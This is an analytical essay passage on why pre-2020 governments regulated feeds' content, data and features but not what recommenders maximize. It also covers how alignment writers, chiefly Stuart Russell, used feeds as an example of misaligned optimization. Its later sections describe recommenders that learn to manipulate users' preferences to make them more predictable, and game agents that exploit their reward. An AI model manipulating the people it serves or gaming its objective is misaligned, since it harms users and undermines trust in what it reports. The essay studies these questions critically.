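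The comparison understates how much testing platforms already did. Facebook and YouTube constantly ran randomized trials on live users, which is more than most industries do, but no outsider chose the outcome to measure. A company that tests a new formula on comments and daily visits will learn little about whether it makes people angrier or more extreme. The proposal is useful mainly because somebody else would decide what counts as a side effect and could refuse approval.

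Other parts of drug approval are harder to apply to recommenders. A recommender, unlike a drug, changes after approval because it learns from new data every day. A trial on a small group also misses effects that appear only when everyone uses the system. If a ranking formula rewards outrage, people who post will hardly adapt to it while it covers 1% of users, but they will once it covers the whole platform. Nitzberg and Groth's simulations were meant to catch this kind of effect, but nobody had a model of society reliable enough to use for approving or rejecting a product. Nitzberg and Groth also described feeds as using "adaptive reinforcement learning", which suggests systems that optimize over long periods, although the best-documented feeds of the time mostly scored single items for immediate reactions.

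No government has adopted the proposal. The closest requirement is the duty to assess critical new features under Article 34, but the platform does the assessment itself and generally does not have to wait for permission.

### What the Council of Europe recognized in 2019

The most explicit official account of the problem from before 2020 came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. It had 47 member states (Chochon, 2019, *Committee of Ministers*), whose representatives adopted the *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers on the manipulative capabilities* (2019) on 13 February.

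The ministers wrote that data-driven systems continuously seek the best solution "within the given parameters specified by their developers". At scale, they wrote, such processes "inevitably prioritise certain values over others" and so shape the surroundings in which people think and decide, including people who do not use the systems. They said that the result may benefit some groups and harm others. Their account is close to how alignment researchers describe a misaligned objective, although the ministers did not claim that the specified goal was the wrong one.

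The ministers also warned that machine learning can predict choices and influence emotions and thoughts, "sometimes subliminally", and that personalized persuasion might weaken people's *cognitive autonomy*, their ability to form opinions and decide for themselves. They described these effects as "underexplored" and the wider effects on human rights as "understudied". The declaration is therefore good evidence that governments had noticed the danger, but not of how large it was.

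Two of the requests to member states concerned the gap in the law. One was for senior attention to a concern that "often falls in between established mandates of relevant authorities", meaning that it often had no clear regulator. The other was to consider protections that go beyond existing ideas of personal data and privacy. In early 2019, 47 governments were therefore acknowledging that privacy law might not be enough.

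The remaining language is very cautious, and none of it is binding. The ministers say states should consider the need for new frameworks, start public debates about where persuasion becomes manipulation, and take "appropriate and proportionate measures". The words "engagement", "feed" and "recommender" never appear, and the ministers did not ask any company to disclose or change what its systems maximize. Their concrete examples are mostly about data, micro-targeting and elections, perhaps because the Cambridge Analytica scandal was less than a year old.

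### Effects, visibility and the objective

The table compares these rules by what each would still allow a company to do if it wanted to keep maximizing predicted engagement.

| Rule | What the company may still maximize |
|---|---|
| Meta's housing settlement | Auction value, as long as variance stays within the limits |
| *Google Shopping* and the Digital Markets Act | Anything, if rivals get equal treatment |
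| Disclosure of ranking factors | Anything it is willing to describe |
| The option without profiling | Anything, though without personal data for users who opt out |
| SMART bill | Anything, without the banned features |
| SB 976 | Anything, but with personal data for minors only if a parent consents |
| Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act | Anything whose serious risks it has adequately reduced |
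| China's 2022 rules | Anything that does not lead to addiction or overspending and that suits official values |
| Wired proposal | Anything that passes the trial |

Disclosure makes the objective more visible. The limits on features and data make it harder to pursue. Most of the others restrict its effects, and here the line between an effect and an objective is less sharp than it seems. Let $E(r)$ be the engagement that a ranking $r$ produces, and $H(r)$ some measure of harm. A rule on effects tells the company to maximize $E(r)$ while keeping $H(r)$ below a limit. Under standard mathematical conditions, the company then does the same as if it were maximizing

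$$E(r)-\lambda H(r)$$

for some number $\lambda\geq 0$, which acts as a price on harm. The stricter the limit, the higher the price. A strict enough rule on effects can therefore change a feed as much as a new objective would, and Meta's multiplier on housing bids works in roughly this way. This is the best argument for leaving the objective to companies and regulating the results.

Giving harm a weight in a platform's formula works only if somebody can measure the harm, $H$. In the housing case the harm was easy to count, because the Fair Housing Act already named the protected groups and Meta could estimate how many people in each had seen an ad. Under Articles 34 and 35, companies are expected to limit damage to civic debate and mental well-being, but regulators have no agreed unit for measuring either. Without one, a platform cannot set a weight for the harm, and a regulator cannot easily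 prove that the weight is too low.

On this evidence, "nearly all" is right about objectives but wrong about ranking in general. Before 2020, the EU had forced Google to change its results, HUD had challenged the effects of predicted engagement in one class of ads, and China had made ByteDance promise a feed with different values. None of them told a company which measure of user behaviour it could maximize. The newer laws give regulators more power to demand changes, but the Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok did not specify what TikTok's recommender should maximize instead.

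## Why no rule reached the objective before 2020

By 2019 governments had shown that they could change a ranking, and the Council of Europe had described what large-scale optimization might do to people's opinions. There are six main explanations for why no government then regulated what feeds maximized. The law may have lacked a category for a system that pursues a goal, or lawmakers may have seen automation as a series of separate decisions. Ranking may be protected speech. The evidence of harm may have stayed inside the companies, or competition authorities may have seen no injury in a free service. Or governments may simply have preferred not to intervene.

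Several of these could be true at once. But they predict different things, for example about which countries should have acted first.

### Publisher, host or data controller

Before 2020, judges and regulators who dealt with a recommender had to fit it into an existing category. American courts asked whether the company was a publisher, and European courts asked whether it was a host. Data protection authorities treated it as a *data controller*, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A company's legal position under these categories hardly depends on what its software maximizes. If the lack of a suitable category explains why no rule reached the objective, the objective should have come up in court and made no difference, as happened in *Force v. Facebook*.

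The explanation is weaker for legislatures, because they can create categories and had models to copy. American law requires investment advisers to act in their clients' interest, which limits the goals an adviser may pursue, whatever method he uses to pick investments. In December 2018, Senator Brian Schatz and other Democrats introduced the Data Care Act, which would have imposed a similar *duty of loyalty* on online services. It would have barred a service from using personal data to benefit itself at a user's expense if this would foreseeably cause material physical or financial harm, or if a reasonable user would find it unexpected and highly offensive.

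A plaintiff could have used that duty to challenge a feed's objective, although a user who had lost only his evenings to it would have struggled to show physical or financial harm. Congress never voted on the bill, but the bill shows that the idea of regulating a service's loyalties was available by 2018. The lack of a category therefore cannot explain why Congress did not adopt such a duty.

### Rules written for single decisions

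Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant automated decisions, such as refusing a loan. A person who sees 200 posts a day is subject to 73,000 ranking decisions a year, and hardly any of them would count as significant. If officials generally thought about automation this way, their early AI frameworks would probably have covered loans, jobs and medical care and mostly left out feeds.

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, published guidelines under which trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* recognized the danger that critics saw in feeds, warning that AI systems can shape behaviour in ways people may not notice, including through manipulation, herding and conditioning. But the legal protection it emphasized was Article 22 of the GDPR. It used music recommendation as an example of a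 system that raises fewer ethical concerns than one proposing medical treatment. Its examples of critical concerns were tracking people, AI systems that pass for human, scoring citizens, and autonomous weapons.

A month later, 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The OECD defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", which includes a recommendation feed. The countries wanted AI to benefit people and the planet, but they did not say how a company should choose an objective or who should check it. They also wanted people harmed by an AI system to be able to challenge its outcome, which makes more sense for a rejected job application than for a year of recommended videos. The OECD added a reference to AI amplifying misinformation only when it revised the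 principles in 2024.

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (February 2020) came closer. It noted that online intermediaries use AI to prioritize information for their users, and that this can affect free expression, privacy and political freedoms. However, it proposed binding requirements only for high-risk applications, with voluntary ones for the rest. The think tank cep, in an assessment also titled *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed this approach as a way to avoid overly strict regulation. An application would normally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its particular use were risky. The Commission's examples of risky sectors were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of government. Some uses, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification, would count as high-risk in any sector, but the Commission did not list feeds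 among them.

The think tank complained that the Commission had not defined "high-risk" precisely enough. In July 2020 the EU's Economic and Social Committee also asked for a revised definition, according to Agence Europe's *EESC recommends that definition of risk related to artificial intelligence be reviewed*. The Commission may have left out feeds partly because it was preparing a separate law on online platforms.

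These frameworks support the explanation fairly well. Press coverage of AI policy often had the same focus. When the Council of Europe issued broader guidelines on algorithms in 2020, Hellard's *Council of Europe urges a "precautionary" approach to algorithmic systems* illustrated the danger with an Amazon hiring tool that had been biased against women.

But officials could think beyond single decisions. In a 2019 declaration by the same organization, the Council of Europe ministers expressed concern about the "distributional outcomes" of optimization as a whole. Lawmakers also knew how to deal with harms that are trivial one at a time. The exhaust from one car trip does no noticeable harm, but governments limit car emissions because there are millions of trips. So the focus on single decisions explains why general AI frameworks missed feeds, but a determined legislature could have overcome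 it without much difficulty.

### Whether ranking is speech

In the United States, a law dictating how companies rank posts might violate the First Amendment, and court rulings before 2020 gave companies some support for this view. In 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma treated Google's page rankings as protected opinions, and in 2014 another in New York held that the search engine Baidu could leave out material about democracy in China. Courts had also struck down several laws that Congress passed in the 1990s to keep children away from online pornography (Goldman 2024). A cautious legislator might reasonably have expected courts to strike down a law about feeds too.

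The Supreme Court first considered the question directly in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Texas and Florida had passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The Texas law barred platforms from removing, labelling or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. When platforms use their own standards to choose or order posts, "they are making expressive choices", much like newspaper editors or parade organizers. Texas could not override those choices merely to get what it considered a better balance of opinions.

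The majority left two large gaps. One is which government interests can justify regulation. The Court had earlier allowed a rule requiring cable companies to carry local television stations, because its purpose was to save local broadcasting, not to influence which opinions people heard. The justices wrote that many interests relating to social media could justify regulation. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, from the privacy group EPIC, therefore argues that the government may regulate even curation based on a platform's guidelines if it has a valid interest. *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms*, a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, argues instead that the ruling casts significant doubt on laws restricting personalized feeds.

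In a footnote, the majority also said it was not dealing with feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", without regard to independent standards for content. Justice Barrett wrote separately that if people decide to remove posts supporting a candidate and write software to find them, the First Amendment protects that decision because the software carries out their choice. She thought the answer might be different for software that automatically shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like.

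State courts have since relied on that footnote against TikTok. Fourteen attorneys general sued the company in October 2024 over features that allegedly harm young users. At least ten have defeated its motions to dismiss, although some judges gave other reasons, such as that free speech does not protect false statements to consumers. Zhao, a Harvard law student, defends these rulings in the 2026 note *TikTok After Moody* and proposes a test based on the data a recommender receives and the objective it maximizes. Illinois alleges that TikTok's system uses only records of what users did, with no information about the videos themselves, and that it maximizes engagement. Zhao argues that, if so, the system cannot pass on its makers' opinions about videos, because they never gave it any.

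Zhao answers two objections from law professors. Jack Balkin argues that engagement is itself a human goal that people programmed the software to pursue. Zhao replies that this argument would protect almost any ordering, even newest-first, if the company claimed it wanted to show people relevant posts. Stuart Benjamin points out that cable companies chose channels partly by guessing what customers wanted, and courts still protected their choices. Zhao answers that a person who picks a channel for its popularity cannot help also judging its content.

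Balkin is right that somebody chose the goal, but choosing a goal does not necessarily express an opinion. For example, a supermarket manager who puts sweets by the till to sell more of them is not expressing an opinion about sweets.

Zhao's argument is weaker on the facts. Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, whom he cites, think the class of feeds covered by the footnote is "probably close to nil", because every platform moderates content. TikTok said in 2020 that its recommendations take account of captions, sounds and hashtags, which are features of the videos. Feeds of the 2010s typically combined scores based on predicted behaviour with demotions under the platform's own rules. A court would have to decide whether to examine these steps separately, as Zhao does in distinguishing recommending from moderation, or treat the feed as a single product.

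If courts do separate the steps, lawmakers will find it easier under the First Amendment to restrict ranking for engagement than to choose what replaces it. A ban on using predicted comments to rank posts would have a fair chance of being upheld, because it would favour no opinion. A requirement to favour civil or accurate posts would be much harder to defend. The companies would also gain protection if they ranked posts by their own views of quality, which is the kind of change many critics of engagement want.

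The First Amendment cannot be the main reason that no rule limited what a feed may maximize before 2020, because the EU had no such rule either. Speech protections are weaker in Europe, where the European Convention on Human Rights allows proportionate restrictions on expression for purposes such as health and the rights of others. In the United States, the bills on endless scrolling and filter bubbles failed in Congress before any court could consider them. The First Amendment probably discouraged some legislators, and it has certainly shaped the lawsuits since.

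### Evidence inside the companies

One explanation is that regulators did not act because they could not see the problem. When a factory poisons a river, people downstream get sick and can compare their experiences. Someone whose feed makes him slightly angrier each month may never notice, and he cannot see the feed he would have had under another formula. The company can compare the effects of different formulas because it runs randomized tests, but Section 230 ended most lawsuits before the plaintiffs could demand documents.

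In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave tens of thousands of pages of internal documents to the US securities regulator, Congress and the press. Without these documents, nobody outside the company could have known how much more a comment counted than a like, or that data scientists had linked angry reactions to misinformation in 2019, the year before Facebook stopped giving those reactions any weight. A user who saw an insulting post at the top of his feed could not tell whether the ranking formula had put it there or his friends liked insulting posts.

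Outside researchers had little chance to study these systems. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook sharply restricted the data that outsiders could collect automatically. It also promised academics a large dataset on what people shared, but in September 2021 it admitted that the data had mistakenly left out about half of its American users, which affected research already under way.

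The documents also show that in 2019 Facebook's researchers reported complaints from European political parties that the 2018 formula rewarded attacks. According to Hagey and Horwitz, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. The people complaining had direct access to lawmakers, and some were lawmakers themselves. They knew roughly how the formula affected their work, though they didn't know its weights. The harm was therefore sometimes concentrated enough for those affected to complain, although the parties had taken their complaint to Facebook.

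Some regulators already had the power to investigate how companies optimized for engagement. The FTC can order companies to hand over information for a study even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In December 2020 it used this power to ask nine social media and video companies how they measure, promote and research user engagement. It could have sent the same questions in 2015. Its long investigation of Facebook before the 2019 settlement was about privacy.

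Later events make hidden evidence look even less decisive. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, including its duty to assess risks from recommender systems, in December 2020, nine months before newspapers began to publish Haugen's documents, so the leak cannot have been necessary for that law. Nor was the leak enough to make the United States Congress pass a law on ranking in the following year. The documents had more effect in the courts. In November 2021 a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram's effects on young people, and states later sued.

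Secrecy probably had a larger effect on what a rule could have contained. A legislator in 2018 could have believed that feeds rewarded outrage. But to limit the weight that Facebook's feed gave to comments, the legislator would have needed to know that comments had a weight, how large it was, and what happened when Facebook lowered it in tests.

### Competition law and free services

Competition authorities usually look for higher prices, lower output or less choice. Facebook and YouTube charged most users nothing, so there was no price to raise. Output is even more misleading for a feed, because economists would normally conclude that a product is getting better if customers use it for longer each year. YouTube itself interpreted watch time as a sign that viewers were happier. An authority that agreed would have counted a successful engagement maximizer as a benefit to consumers.

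The explanation predicts that authorities would leave free services alone, which they did only in some cases. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012. When the European Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it said that privacy concerns about combining the two companies' data were outside competition law. But the Commission also fined Google in 2017 over a search engine that was free to its users, and Germany's competition authority ruled against Facebook in 2019 over how it collected data. Neither authority needed to find a price increase. Because advertisers pay, even a traditional analysis had prices to examine.

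More competition might not have helped. Companies that compete for attention have more reason to maximize engagement, because if one of them gives up a tenth of its watch time to make users happier, a rival may take that time. In 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly, largely because TikTok and YouTube compete with it for users' time. That competition had pushed Meta to show more short videos chosen by software, but it had not given users a feed with a different objective. Even a competition authority that fully understood in 2015 how much attention users were giving up would have needed another kind of law to deal with the objective.

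### A policy of restraint

The simplest explanation is that governments did not want to regulate. In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Under its five principles, the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions. Where governments had to act, they should aim for a predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment. They should also recognize that the internet differed from older media, and support online commerce worldwide. Bill Clinton's advisers were thinking about tariffs, taxes and electronic contracts, and feeds did not exist yet. But the policy put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted a new rule, and it long outlasted his presidency. Goldman calls American regulators of the 1990s and early 2000s "surprisingly deferential". As late as November 2018, the United States signed a trade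 agreement with Canada and Mexico that included protection for online services modelled on Section 230.

Europe was less deferential about data and competition, but its policy on ranking was similar. In October 2018 Facebook, Google and Twitter signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Their commitments included investing in technology to prioritize relevant, authentic and authoritative information in search results and feeds. This is evidence against most of the other explanations, because European officials had identified ranking as part of a problem and knew what kind of change they wanted, but asked the companies to make it voluntarily.

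The companies had reason to cooperate, because voluntary changes can make a law look unnecessary. In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking Facebook's rules, and that Facebook would counter this by reducing their distribution. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures or claiming the earth is flat. The change began with a small set of videos in the United States, and YouTube said it would affect less than 1% of its videos. People could still find the affected videos through search or subscriptions.

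The steep fall in viewing that YouTube later reported suggests its change was more than publicity. But both companies added exceptions to the ranking and left its main objective in place. A platform can also reverse a voluntary change at any time. Meta began reducing political content in its feeds in 2021, then said in January 2025 that it would bring more of it back. It needed no regulator's permission for either decision.

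The effect of lobbying is harder to assess. Facebook spent nearly $17 million lobbying the US federal government in 2019, but that covered many subjects, and most of the bills that might have affected feeds were too far from passing to need much opposition. Lobbying probably helped maintain the policy of restraint rather than create it.

### Comparing the United States, Europe and China

The table shows which of the proposed obstacles existed in each place in the late 2010s.

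| Possible obstacle | United States | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong constitutional protection for ranking | Probably | No | No |
| Broad immunity for recommendations | Yes | Partly | No |
| Companies kept their test results private | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least from the public |
| Policy of leaving feeds largely to companies | Yes | Mostly | Only until 2017 |
| Government pressure on a feed's values before 2020 | Little | Voluntary code | Direct orders |

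Europe has no First Amendment and still adopted no rule, so constitutional protection does not explain the gap there. China acted without a new legal category, a theory of how free services hurt consumers, or a public record of leaked documents or randomized studies. Its officials already supervised newspapers and television, and they applied the same approach to Toutiao when they disliked what its software promoted. In March 2019 China's internet regulator also began a trial of a "youth mode" on short-video apps, with a daily time limit and a smaller selection of videos.

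This makes political will the best explanation for whether a government acted. The conclusion is tentative because there are only three cases, and they differ in almost everything else. China also shows that political will is not enough to produce a rule on the objective. Its officials asked for different content and, for children, shorter sessions. They had the power to tell ByteDance to stop maximizing predicted viewing, but there is no public sign that they did so before 2020.

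The most likely reason that even willing governments did not go further is that the objective was hard to see. An official can see vulgar jokes, advertisements for loans or a child who will not put down the phone, and can write a rule about each of them, but the ranking weights do not appear on the screen. The missing category, the focus on single decisions and the companies' secrecy all led the governments that did act towards rules on content, data and features rather than the objective.

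### The case for restraint

Some people would argue that governments were right to wait, because nobody had shown that engagement ranking did serious harm. The Council of Europe ministers themselves wrote that the dangers had "only recently become apparent" and called for independent research. Later studies of harm have not made early rules easy to justify.

Governments have also misjudged new media before. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, partly because the studies behind it did not prove that such games make children aggressive. A rule on feeds based on the evidence available in 2015 might have been a similar mistake.

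YouTube's history is a better argument for restraint. In 2011, many people thought watch time was a better measure of what viewers wanted than clicks. If a legislature had responded to clickbait that year by requiring video services to rank by watch time, YouTube would have had to keep doing so after its own engineers found that watch time was a poor guide to satisfaction. Companies changed their objectives several times in the 2010s, much faster than a legislature would have amended a statute, and at least some of the changes were improvements.

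This is a strong argument against writing a particular objective into law, but a much weaker one against finding out what the objectives were. A law could have required companies to report their ranking weights to a regulator, or to let independent researchers measure outcomes in tests the companies were already running, without fixing any formula in place. Such a law would have had drawbacks, including risks to privacy and trade secrets, but governments routinely accept these when they inspect banks and drug makers.

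Governments waited for proof of harm, while the companies controlled most of the data that could have supplied or refuted it. Waiting also made the case for restraint harder to challenge, because by the time anyone asked for the data, billions of people had used these feeds for years and a comparable population that had not was much harder to find.

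## Russell's argument and why alignment writers chose this example

While governments waited for proof of harm, AI researchers used feeds to show what can go wrong when people give a machine the wrong goal. Stuart Russell makes the best-known version of this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers about keeping control of machines that may become more capable than people. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote a leading AI textbook and founded CHAI, the research group whose executive director proposed testing feeds in trials like those used for drugs.

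### Five premises

Feeds take up about a page of the book's first chapter. Russell offers them as "an inkling of the fire we're playing with". He concedes that the algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent", but points out that they influence billions of people directly. His argument has five premises:

1. A feed's algorithm maximizes click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items it presents.
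2. Clicks are not the same as what people want.
3. What the algorithm shows can change its users, including their preferences.
4. Users who are more predictable click more, because the algorithm can pick better items for them.
5. The algorithm therefore learns to make its users more predictable, and society suffers as a result.

Russell does not spell out the second premise in this passage, but his wider argument about objectives depends on it. To illustrate the fourth, he says that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. (He allows that die-hard centrists may also reliably click on some articles, but finds it hard to imagine which.) The harms he lists are the resurgence of fascism, the breakdown of the social contract behind democracies, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. He adds that the code had "a helping hand from some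 humans".

The first premise was out of date by 2019 if "clicks" is taken literally, because YouTube and Facebook had moved to other measures. *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible* words the premise better, as maximizing "some measure of engagement, like click-through". The rest of the argument works equally well with comments or watch time.

A small invented example shows why the fourth premise is plausible. A user clicks on 10% of the left-wing posts she sees and 10% of the right-wing ones. Her views then harden, and she clicks on 18% of left-wing posts and 2% of right-wing ones. The average of the two rates is still 10%, but a feed that shows her only left-wing posts now gets clicks on 18% of them. Predictability alone is not enough, because a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but of no use to the platform. The feed gains only if users become more predictable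 without becoming less eager to click.

These premises describe two separate faults. Premises 1 and 2 describe a bad proxy, which would be enough to explain clickbait even if feeds had never changed anyone. Evidence that feeds do not manipulate people would therefore not show that clicks are a good objective. Premises 3 to 5 describe manipulation, which a better proxy would not necessarily prevent. A system that maximized perfectly measured satisfaction over many years might still gain by making people easier to satisfy.

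Readers in Russell's own circles noticed that the fifth premise is a strong claim. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a question posted on a forum for effective altruists, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way but doubted that feeds already did, because changing people is hard and a feed has much more to gain from showing them what they already like. zdgroff also distinguished changing what people want from telling them about something new. If YouTube introduces someone to a channel and she then watches every new episode, she has become more predictable, but her tastes may not have changed.

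### The later essay

Russell returned to feeds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, an essay for the collection *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*. He quotes a principle from the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, that people must shape technologies according to human values "instead of allowing technologies to shape humans". He writes that content selection on social media is "perhaps the clearest example" of why the principle is needed. He is using feeds as an example of technology shaping people, which concerns premises 3 to 5 more than the bad proxy.

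Russell's claim about society is much more cautious in the essay. He writes that the effect "may be contributing to growing polarization and extremism in many countries", and he mentions neither fascism nor NATO. He is no more cautious about the mechanism, though, and states without hedging that the algorithms "will, in pursuit of their long-term objective, learn to manipulate humans".

Russell supports the mechanism by citing the Wired article that called for trials of algorithms. It is unclear whether he was citing himself, because he lists the authors as Groth, Nitzberg and Russell, but CHAI credited only Nitzberg and Groth when it announced the article on 15 August 2019. Either way, the article was an opinion piece by people close to Russell, and it reported no experiment in which a feed learned to manipulate anyone.

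### What the example was meant to refute

Russell mainly criticizes what he calls the *standard model* of AI. For most of the field's history, researchers have considered a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces this idea back to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means, not ends. Control theorists, statisticians and economists also optimize an objective that somebody has defined in advance.

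Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, is a clear case. It looks for the policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that gives

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For a feed, $r_t$ might be 1 if the user clicks on the item at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A bad proxy is a mistake in $r_t$. The system has an incentive to change the user only if $\gamma$ is above zero, because the gain comes later. With $\gamma$ at zero, only the next click counts, which is roughly how the best-documented feeds of the 2010s ranked items.

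Russell thinks the standard model came from applying a sensible definition of human intelligence to machines. People are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but nobody has a reason to want machines that pursue objectives different from ours. In the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell points out that the standard model only requires a machine to optimize the objective it was given, not to be good for people. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he thinks writing the objective more carefully can't fix this, because it is impossible to include every goal, exception and caveat and give each the right weight. He compares the situation to a genie that grants three wishes, where people always use the last wish to undo the first two.

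Russell proposes instead that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain about what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. A feed built this way would treat a click as evidence about what a person wants, with no value in itself. That evidence might be misleading, as in his example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed people always act on their preferences would conclude that the player wanted to lose.

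Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to ask. Suppose a feed has a political video that is worth 5 points to a user with probability 0.6 and costs her 5 points with probability 0.4 (the numbers are invented). The average value is 1, so a system that maximizes the average shows the video. If the system can ask her first and she answers correctly, it shows the video only when she wants it, and the expected value rises to 3. In general, if $v$ is the unknown value of an action,

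$$\mathbb{E}[\max(v,0)]\;\geq\;\max(\mathbb{E}[v],0)$$

By similar reasoning, Russell and his colleagues showed that a machine uncertain about people's preferences has no incentive to stop them switching it off.

Russell acknowledges that his proposal does not yet solve the problem of manipulation. Preferences change with experience, so a machine that serves a person must decide whether to serve the preferences she has now or those she will have in ten years. It might also "gradually mold" her preferences to make them easier to satisfy. In *If We Succeed*, Russell lists this among the open problems. He never uses feeds as an example in that paper's case against the standard model.

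One of Russell's objections to the standard model is that people rarely specify an objective correctly, and YouTube's repeated changes of objective support it. But engineers could replace the objective each time, and the software did nothing to stop them. Feeds are therefore poor evidence for the more frightening part of his argument, that a machine with the wrong objective may resist correction.

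### What invented cases lacked

Earlier writers on AI risk had mostly used imaginary machines as examples. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described one that is told to make paperclips and turns the Earth into them, and another that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, used a fictional cleaning robot that might close its eyes to avoid seeing any mess. That year OpenAI also described a real failure, in which a program playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race, but this had no effect outside the game.

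Feeds were real products that billions of people used, whereas a sceptic could dismiss the earlier examples as fantasy or toys. Writers could explain the objective in a sentence, and readers could compare the result with what they saw on their own phones. Feeds were also a counterexample to the common objection that misaligned AI is a worry only if machines become superintelligent.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) describes how Russell used this advantage. He starts with subjects already in the news, such as Facebook, algorithmic bias and self-driving cars, and shows that systems cause trouble by optimizing one easily described quantity. He only then says that a superintelligent system would have the same problem. The reviewer thought the book did its job very well, partly because Russell does not dwell on strange scenarios.

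Russell extends his argument to superintelligence in one sentence: "Now imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do." This step is weaker than it sounds, because by his own account feeds matter because of their reach to billions of people, and they are not particularly intelligent. A simple rule applied to billions of people can do great harm, but we can infer little from this about how the harm would grow if the rule were cleverer.

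Alignment writers used recommender systems as their model of an optimizer, although the law hardly treated them as optimizers. The law dealt with posts and data, while Russell asked what the software was maximizing. The legal gap made the example more useful, because no rule had forced the companies to choose their objectives or to give them up.

Russell wrote in 2022 that researchers must first agree on designs for beneficial AI, so that policymakers have concrete guidance about what to regulate. He also expected economic incentives to support strict standards early on, because a failure would damage a whole industry. Feeds fit this prediction poorly. If they did the harm he describes in *Human Compatible*, it did not damage the industry enough for companies to adopt such standards, and Facebook's revenue kept growing.

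### When the example arrived

Bostrom's best-known examples of goals going wrong do not involve feeds. *Concrete Problems* came closer by briefly mentioning an ad system that shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them still more popular. This is a feedback loop in a commercial recommender, but the example is about which ads win, not about users' preferences.

Feeds became a leading example in 2019. In May, Vendrov and Nixon urged effective altruists, who try to do the most good per dollar or hour, to work on feeds in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. In July, the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Interview with Stuart Russell* opened with a question about the unintended consequences of recommendation algorithms. The Wired article followed in August and *Human Compatible* in October.

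Alignment writers took the criticism partly from people who had worked in the industry. Vendrov and Nixon opened with quotations from the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group founded by former technology workers, and from Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook vice president, who said "dopamine-driven feedback loops" were destroying how society works. Alignment writers mainly added the comparison with more powerful AI.

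### Vendrov and Nixon's estimates

Vendrov and Nixon called a recommender aligned to the extent that it serves what users would want with more information and time to think. One design they suggested would send users a monthly summary of how they had divided their time between politics, sport, entertainment and education. Users would then choose the division they preferred, and the system would steer towards it.

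Their main argument was that work on recommenders would also help align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Both need ways to learn from human feedback and to withstand manipulation by outsiders. Intelligence agencies and companies seeking a higher ranking already attack recommenders constantly. Researchers could also test ideas for recommenders on real people and see the results quickly, which is impossible with AGI because it does not exist yet.

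They also estimated the direct harm. By their figures, people spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on services such as Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time every year. If better recommenders improved that time by 1%, the gain would be a million *quality-adjusted life years* annually, each equal to one year of life in full health. That total depends on the 1%, an assumption they called conservative. They said the true harm could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller.

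They also guessed that fewer than 100 people were working full time on the problem, and that a field of 10 to 30 researchers could bring widespread adoption of aligned recommenders three years closer. They thought solving the problem might solve 1% to 10% of AGI alignment, though they could imagine 0.1% or 90%. They saw about a 30% chance that their model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis. Vendrov added that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

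Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had written papers with Russell, made one of the sharpest criticisms. In a comment on the essay, he went through the four links that Vendrov and Nixon had given as evidence of harm. Two led to news articles, one to a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and one to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, which was not about recommenders. Shah was unsure whether recommenders caused a major problem. In October 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note accepting that the evidence for specific harms was "quite weak and speculative", but said that their main argument did not depend on that evidence.

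Shah also doubted that good intentions would produce better feeds. If a company trained its system on people's considered judgments, the system might remove all the "unvirtuous fun", and people might stop using it. If users could describe the posts they wanted in plain language, many would ask for proof that their opponents are terrible. These examples support Russell's view that objectives are hard to specify, though Shah used them to argue for leaving feeds alone until someone had identified a definite problem.

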